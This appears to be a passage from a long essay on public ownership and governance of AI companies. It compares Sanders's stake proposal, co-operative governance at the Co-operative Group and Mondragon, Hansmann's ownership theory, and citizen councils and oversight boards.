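The reports of the talks don't mention the administration asking for a board seat, although the American Action Forum expects that a stake would bring government directors. In earlier deals, the administration took a director and a veto at US Steel, but when it bought about 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025, it accepted no seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

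| Plan or deal | Public's financial stake | Board seats and votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | As many seats as the shares can win |
| El-Sayed's platform | 50% | A majority of the board |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not specified | None proposed |
| OpenAI's idea of a government stake | 5% | None reported |
| Intel | About 10% | No seat; votes mostly with the board |
| US Steel | None | One director and a veto over certain decisions |

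US Steel and Anthropic's trust show that a public body could hold board seats without a share of the profits. Separating votes from profits would remove much of the conflict that Schneier on Security describes, since a director's vote would no longer affect a payment to voters. Sanders combines them because he wants both the wealth and the control, and stock is a familiar way to get both. But a company could issue the public shares with votes and no dividends, while Congress taxed its profits in cash. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who dislikes the idea of "big government" owning "Big Tech", told reporters he was open to paying for a fund by taxing AI companies.

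### Polls and prospects

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 69% of 1,690 adults surveyed in late June supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. When the question named Sanders, support fell to 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. The published results don't show whether people wanted government directors or would accept the immunity clause. In the same survey, 81% thought the government should be able to block the release of a risky AI system, a power that doesn't depend on owning shares.

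Other polls suggest more caution. Voters in August 2025 wanted the government to sell its Intel stock as quickly as possible, by 43% to 32% (Napolitan News Service, 2025). The phrase "a fund owned by the American public" may simply sound better than government ownership of a company.

The bill had no cosponsors listed when Sanders released it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) records that it went to committee the day he introduced it and lists no further progress. Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

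## Co-operatives and citizen councils

Under Sanders's bill, a federal commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors on the public's behalf. The people a co-operative serves or employs own it and elect its board themselves. Some co-operatives have millions of voters, so they offer evidence of what happens when ordinary people choose the directors of a complicated company.

### One member, one vote

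A co-operative's members may be its customers, workers or suppliers. Each buys a small stake, often a single £1 share, and has one vote however much they invest, so nobody can buy control. Members divide any profit according to how much they use the business, for example through a dividend on their shopping.

Equal votes cause trouble when a co-operative combines groups of very different sizes. France created a legal form for such co-operatives in 2001, the *société coopérative d'intérêt collectif* (SCIC), or co-operative of collective interest. An SCIC needs at least three kinds of member, normally including its workers and the people who use its services, and local authorities often join too. Members can vote in separate "colleges", each with a fixed weight of between 10% and 50% of the total vote. The amount of money a college has invested cannot determine its weight.

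Suppose an SCIC that makes translation software has 20 workers, 5,000 users and three town councils as members. If each member had one vote, the users would hold 99.5% of the votes. The SCIC instead gives the workers' college 40%, the users' college 35% and the councils' college 25%, so one worker's vote counts nearly 300 times as much as one user's. The members then vote on a plan to license the users' translations to an AI developer.

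| College | Weight | Members in favour | Support if votes count proportionally | Support if each college votes as a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 40% | 15 of 20 | 30% | 40% |
| Users | 35% | 2,000 of 5,000 | 14% | 0% |
| Town councils | 25% | 1 of 3 | 8.3% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 52.3% | 40% |

The same votes pass the plan under proportional counting and defeat it under block voting. With one vote per member, it would also fail, by 3,007 to 2,016. Whoever writes the voting rules therefore has great influence over later decisions, and there is no formula for how much a worker's vote should count relative to a user's.

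Reserving board seats for small groups is a simpler way to protect them. Co-operatives UK's *Who is on our board* lists directors for categories of member, including worker and consumer co-operatives.

### The Co-operative Group before 2014

Britain's Co-operative Group runs food shops and funeral homes, and until 2013 it fully owned a bank. It had about 8 million members and 90,000 employees that year. Yet fewer than one member in 10,000 could vote for its directors, according to Myners's *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (2014).

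Ordinary members voted only for 48 local committees. The roughly 600 people on those committees elected seven regional boards and 15 of the main board's 21 directors. Five more directors came from independent co-operatives that bought goods through the Group. The 15 "lay" directors had to keep their seats on a local committee and a regional board, and a new member needed at least five years to rise through all three levels. Only about 35 people were eligible for the lay seats.

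The regions also cast 78% of the votes at general meetings and the independent co-operatives cast 22%, because the Group weighted votes by purchases. Changing the rules needed a two-thirds majority. If three regions had 12% of the votes each, and a majority of each region's 18 delegates decided how it voted, 30 delegates could block a reform that eight million members wanted.

### What Myners found

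The Group's bank took over Britannia, a member-owned mortgage lender, in 2009. The deal left the bank with a £1.5 billion shortfall in its finances, according to *Extent of Co-op shambles laid bare by Lord Myners*, a news story archived by News Sniffer. American hedge funds took control of the bank, and the Group lost £2.5 billion in 2013. Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister who had chaired the bank and sat on the Group's board, told Parliament that the bank had about £3 billion of assets, when it actually had £47 billion.

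The Group asked Paul Myners, a former government minister and company chairman, to review its governance. He called the board "manifestly dysfunctional". Its lay directors included a plasterer, a nurse and a farmer. Some admitted relying on the few accountants among them to understand the Group's finances. During a discussion of how to change customers' view of the food business, one lay director interrupted to ask whether a loaf of bread would cost the same in every shop. Myners told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that choosing most of the board through lay elections was a "systemic flaw".

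Myners did not think training would help, because he believed directors could learn to oversee a business of that size only by holding senior jobs in similar organisations. He also found that regional boards told their directors what to ask and how to vote, even though the law required directors to serve the whole Group. Directors who faced re-election at three levels found it hard to take bad news back to the people who elected them.

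The evidence that these directors were out of their depth is strong, but it is weaker as a case against elections. Royal Bank of Scotland had an experienced professional board and still needed a government rescue in 2008. The five directors from independent co-operatives did have business experience, and they didn't prevent the Group's losses either. Myners himself described the members' control as a "façade", because so few people could vote or stand. The Group had never tested an election in which its millions of members could choose among qualified candidates.

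### A professional majority and four members' seats

Myners proposed a board of independent professionals and executives, with no lay directors. All members would vote on the directors, and a separate elected council would question the board and guard the Group's values. John Thanassoulis, a professor at Warwick Business School, objected that the independent directors would be "almost unassailable" without members on the board (University of Warwick, *Co-operative Group had poor strategic direction and made bad choices*).

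The Group compromised in August 2014, when a special meeting voted unanimously for reform, according to Mondaq's *One member one vote system used by members at Co-op Group AGM*. The new board had an independent chair, five other independent directors, two executives and three directors nominated by members, according to Co-op Group's *The Co-operative group launches a further drive for member directors*. Members later gained a fourth seat. All directors, including those nominated by members, must meet a standard of competence. A council of 100 elected members replaced the regional boards as the members' main forum, but did not inherit the boards' power to block reforms.

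Members can now vote on every director, but the board picks the independent candidates and puts them forward for approval. The members' own seats also draw few candidates, with three people standing for two seats in 2025.

According to Co-op Group's *Motions* (2026), votes to elect directors, appoint auditors and authorise political spending bind the board, while motions on how the Group does business are only advisory. At the 2025 AGM, 91% of voters asked the board to consider a timetable for switching to slower-growing breeds of chicken. A director told the meeting that changing breeds was "not the right option at this moment in time", Co-operative News' *Highlights from the Co-op Group AGM in Manchester* reported.

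At that meeting, 73% also voted to ask the board to stop all trade with Israel. The next month the Group announced that it would stop buying from a list of countries with serious human rights abuses, including Israel. Co-op Group's *Our Co-op's 2025 results* connects the decision to a campaign for peace and co-operation and does not mention the vote. The motion may still have mattered, because the board knew that a large majority of the owners who voted wanted it to act. Ben & Jerry's directors, by contrast, had pursued a narrower version of this policy against their company's owner.

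### How many members vote?

The reform gave members more power over the board, but fewer of them have voted since. More than 90,000 people took part in the first annual meeting under the new rules, in 2015, compared with 238,000 in the 2013 local committee elections. The table uses figures from Myners, Co-op Group (2026), and Co-op Group's *Co-op member-owners make their voices heard as part of today's AGM* (2026).

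| Vote | Approximate number voting | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local committees, 2011 | 350,000 | 7.2 million | 4.9% |
| Local committees, 2012 | 220,000 | 7.6 million | 2.9% |
| Local committees, 2013 | 238,000 | 7.9 million | 3.0% |
| Annual meeting, 2024 | 43,000 | 6.2 million at year end | 0.7% |
| Annual meeting, 2025 | 52,000 | 6.5 million | 0.8% |
| Annual meeting, 2026 | at least 78,000 | 7.4 million | 1.1% |

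These percentages understate turnout among eligible members, because members must spend a minimum amount to vote. In 2013, 8.5% of those who received ballot papers returned them. Turnout can be higher when the decision is more important. Southern Co-op, a smaller society, had about 300,000 members when it voted in 2026 on merging with the Group. Convenience Store reported 16,091 votes at the second meeting, or about 5% of members.

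Low turnout makes it easier for an organised minority to win and weakens voters' control over directors. In *The Co-op’s mistake was to detach responsibility from power*, the economist John Kay recalled that millions of voters re-elected him to the board of the Halifax, then a member-owned mortgage lender. He felt that his accountability was "really to my colleagues and my conscience". He felt much the same after the Halifax became an ordinary company and shareholders elected him.

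The Co-op Group has had trouble even with professional directors. It made an underlying operating loss of £35 million in 2025, partly because of a cyberattack. Its chief executive left in 2026 and its chair resigned that August (Harvey, 2026, *Debbie White steps down as chair of Co-op Group*). The remaining directors, not the members, will choose the next chief executive.

### Mondragon

Mondragon, in Spain's Basque Country, is a federation of about 80 co-operatives with some 70,000 workers. The worker-members of each co-operative elect its governing council, with one vote each, and the council appoints the chief executive. A new member typically invests around €15,000, so members can lose their savings as well as their jobs through a bad decision. They also know the business from working in it, whereas most members of the Co-operative Group know theirs as customers.

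Knowledge and a personal stake did not guarantee good decisions. Fagor, Mondragon's household appliance maker, had borrowed heavily to expand abroad before Spain's housing market collapsed. It became insolvent in 2013, the year of the Co-operative Group's crisis. Mondragon's other co-operatives refused to rescue it again, but they found new jobs or early retirement for most of its Basque members. Fagor's workers in Poland and France were employees of subsidiaries rather than members, so they had no vote on the strategy that led to their job losses and no claim to a job elsewhere in Mondragon.

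Mondragon's co-operatives also limit conflict among voters. They keep the highest salaries to a modest multiple of the lowest, and each co-operative can leave the federation. Two of the most successful, Orona and Ulma, left after a vote of their members in December 2022.

### Hansmann's theory of ownership

Henry Hansmann, the law professor who doubts that employees are good at controlling companies, tried to explain in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) why investors own most large companies and co-operatives flourish only in some industries. A company's investors, workers, customers or suppliers could own it. The groups that don't own it must rely on contracts with it, which may leave them open to exploitation.

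Let O_j be the cost of ownership by group j, and let C_i be the cost to group i of dealing with the company as an outsider. The best owner is the group j that makes this total smallest:

O_j + the sum of C_i for every group i except j

Dairy farmers with only one creamery nearby are an example. As outsiders they would have to accept whatever price the creamery offered, so their C is high. They all sell milk and want a better price for it, so they can run the creamery together without much argument, and their O is low. Farmers do own many dairies.

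Owners have to supervise managers, bear risk and make decisions together. Hansmann thinks the last of these explains a great deal. Investors may disagree about politics, but they all gain when the company becomes more valuable. Customers have less in common. One director of the Co-operative Group told Myners that some of his colleagues wanted a dividend, some low prices, some to do good and some "free range chickens".

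When the people who control a company want different things, a majority can approve a plan that does more harm than good. If 51 members each gain £10 from a plan and the other 49 each lose £100, the plan passes and the members as a whole lose £4,390. Voting may also fail to produce a stable result, for example when three groups with equal votes disagree about releasing a new translation model.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
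|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Release now | Delay for tests | Cancel |
| Customers | Delay for tests | Cancel | Release now |
| Translators who may lose work | Cancel | Release now | Delay for tests |

The translators dislike a delay most because they would not know whether to retrain. Two groups prefer releasing now to delaying, two prefer delaying to cancelling, and two prefer cancelling to releasing now. Every option loses to another, so the chair decides what happens to the model by setting the order of votes. If the first vote is between release and delay, release wins and then loses to cancellation. If it is between delay and cancellation, delay wins and then loses to release.

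A company whose stakeholders are everyone would have the highest decision costs. Hansmann's reasoning suggests leaving control with one fairly united group and protecting everyone else by law. He also argues that a nonprofit, which has no owners, may serve the people who need protection better than any owner would when they can neither supervise a business nor run it together. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust roughly fit this description, but the people they are meant to protect cannot replace the members of either body.

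The formula leaves out the losses of people who never deal with the company, such as translators replaced by a chatbot. Including these losses would strengthen the case for giving outsiders some control but would not make a shared board cheaper to run.

A cheaper arrangement would give the public control over one kind of decision instead of the whole business. People who disagree about prices, wages and profits might still agree that a developer should fix a model that can attack hospitals before selling it.

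### The council in "Shared Code"

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, applies shared control to AI developers. The project is a research organisation that experiments with public participation in technology. *Shared Code* proposes a "stakeholder council" with a changing membership of experts and members of the public. A company would refer its most divisive questions to the council, which could use AI tools to gather opinions from around the world before it deliberated.

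Schneider and his co-authors leave open whether the council's decisions should bind the company. They suggest that the council could hold a seat on the board or have a contract with the company, as Meta's Oversight Board does. They insist only that the council be independent of the company's leaders. A separate "evaluation jury" of specialists would score the severity of worrying test results.

The council could not itself sit on the board of a Delaware company, because every director there must be a human. It would need a share class that let it choose a director, and that director could not promise to vote as the council instructed. The Co-operative Group's lay directors had similarly divided loyalties, to their regions and to the board. Confidentiality might also prevent the director from telling the council about a dangerous test result, so the council could discuss a model's release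 without knowing about it.

Rotation helps keep members from becoming too close to the company, but each new group has to learn the business again. Staggered terms partly solve this problem. The proposal cites the permanent citizens' council of Belgium's German-speaking community, whose 24 members are chosen by lot, serve for 18 months and leave in stages. They choose subjects for larger citizens' assemblies, and the regional parliament must respond to the results. An AI company could stagger its council in the same way, though the members would still know far less than the managers who briefed them.

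With only one director on the board, the council would gain more from the director's access to information than from the director's vote. The company could allow the director to share specified safety findings with the council. A contract could also give the council the final decision on a short list of questions, so it would not need to win a board vote on them.

### Meta's Oversight Board and the FDA's lay members

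Meta's Oversight Board, which has heard cases since 2020, shows how such a contract can work. Its members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, and they and Meta chose the other early members together. Meta pays for the board through a trust. The board decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and Meta has promised to obey these rulings unless doing so would break the law.

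In 2021 the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the company could not leave it open-ended, and Facebook then limited it to two years. On general policy, the Oversight Board can only make recommendations, and Meta must reply to them. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The Oversight Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. A director might have heard about the plan beforehand, but could not have overruled Meta on individual posts, as the Oversight Board can.

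The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives lay people a smaller role in decisions that can be just as technical. Committees of outside experts advise it on new drugs and medical devices. Many also have a consumer representative, and some have a patient representative, who can usually vote. The FDA publishes most of the evidence before each meeting and normally holds the discussion in public. A lay member with one vote among a dozen can therefore ask a question that the manufacturer has to answer in front of reporters.

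The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisory committees' votes, and it departed from their advice about a fifth of the time between 2008 and 2015 (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019). In 2020 a committee voted on the main evidence for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, with ten members against, one uncertain and none in favour. The FDA approved the drug the next year, and three committee members resigned. Lay advisers at an AI company would be in a weaker position than FDA committee members, because the company would profit from ignoring their advice.

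### Advice and decisions: the Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale, "Democracy Levels", for sorting such arrangements by how much power over a particular kind of decision a company or government has handed to a democratic process. One organisation can be at different levels for different kinds of decision.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
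|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company decides alone | Managers write the rules for releasing a model |
| 1 | Gives advice when the company asks | Meta's Community Forums on AI |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure set in advance | Citizens write the release rules, subject to a veto |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision when the company starts the process | Citizens write release rules that the company cannot veto |
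| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever an agreed condition occurs | Every model above a set capability goes to a citizens' panel |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Citizens' bodies can add new subjects and change the procedure |

Ovadya and colleagues place the Oversight Board at level 4 for individual posts and level 1 for policy advice. The scale measures the transfer of power, so how well a process represents people has to be judged separately. For example, Meta did not design the Oversight Board to represent the public, while it intends its Community Forums to be representative but gives them no power. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against binding a company to a process whose participants are poorly informed or easy to manipulate.

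AI developers have experimented with public input without binding themselves to the results. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to write principles for a model, and later used one of those principles in training a model it released. It had not committed to adopting any, so Ovadya and colleagues count the exercise as level 1 at most. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes similar work whose results would "inform" model tests and release criteria.

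A board seat is hard to place on this scale. One public director out of seven has a vote but cannot decide anything alone, so the public's power may be close to level 1 in practice. Four out of seven could bind the company on any subject, which is much more than the Oversight Board can do. The public's power is therefore better judged by which decisions it could make than by how many seats it holds.

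### Election, lot or nomination

A company that wanted public representatives would still need a way to choose them. The nearest precedent for the global election that Sam Altman imagined in 2016 was in 2000, when ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, let internet users elect five of its 19 directors, one from each of five world regions. About 34,000 people voted, only around 130 of them in Africa. Karl Auerbach, the winner in North America, had to sue ICANN to inspect its records, and a court ruled for him in 2002. That year ICANN replaced the elections with a nominating committee.

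From 2009 Facebook let users worldwide vote on certain policy changes and promised to be bound by the result if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted on a plan to abolish the system, and 88% of them opposed it. Facebook had a billion users, so a binding result would have required about 300 million votes. The company treated the vote as advisory and abolished the system.

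Elections let the public remove representatives, but they favour people with money, fame or an organised following. An AI developer could encourage its users to vote for friendly candidates. Users are also a poor substitute for the public, since people who avoid a product may have good reasons to worry about it.

Choosing members by lot avoids campaigns. Organisers usually invite people at random and then select from the volunteers so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and other traits. If 10% of a population belongs to a minority, a purely random council of 12 has a 28% chance of including none of them (0.9 multiplied by itself 12 times). For an assembly of 100, the chance is about 0.003%. A single director chosen by lottery would not reliably represent anyone, and could be as unprepared as the directors Myners criticised.

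The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, to discuss the climate before that year's United Nations summit. They met mostly online. The organisers picked locations at random, with a higher chance for densely populated places, and local groups then recruited candidates for a second draw. In a group of 100 that matches the world's population, India and China would each have about 18 members and the United States four. American companies and officials might find that hard to accept in a body with power over an American AI developer. Participants would also need interpreters and pay, as well as protection, because someone from an authoritarian country might not feel free to disagree with its government.

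Civil society organisations can nominate people with relevant knowledge. The FDA has chosen consumer representatives this way. Consumer organisations put forward candidates and vote on a shortlist, and the winner normally gets the place. But somebody has to decide which organisations can take part. A company could favour groups that it funds, and well-staffed charities in rich countries would have an advantage over data labellers and translators in poorer countries.

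An AI developer could combine these methods. Unions, consumer groups and scientific academies from several regions could nominate candidates able to read a safety report and a balance sheet. An assembly of 100 or more people, chosen by lot from around the world, could question the candidates in public and elect one as a director. A new assembly could meet every two years to review the director's work and decide whether to keep him or her. This process would cost far less than a global election, and the company's managers would have no part in choosing or dismissing the director.
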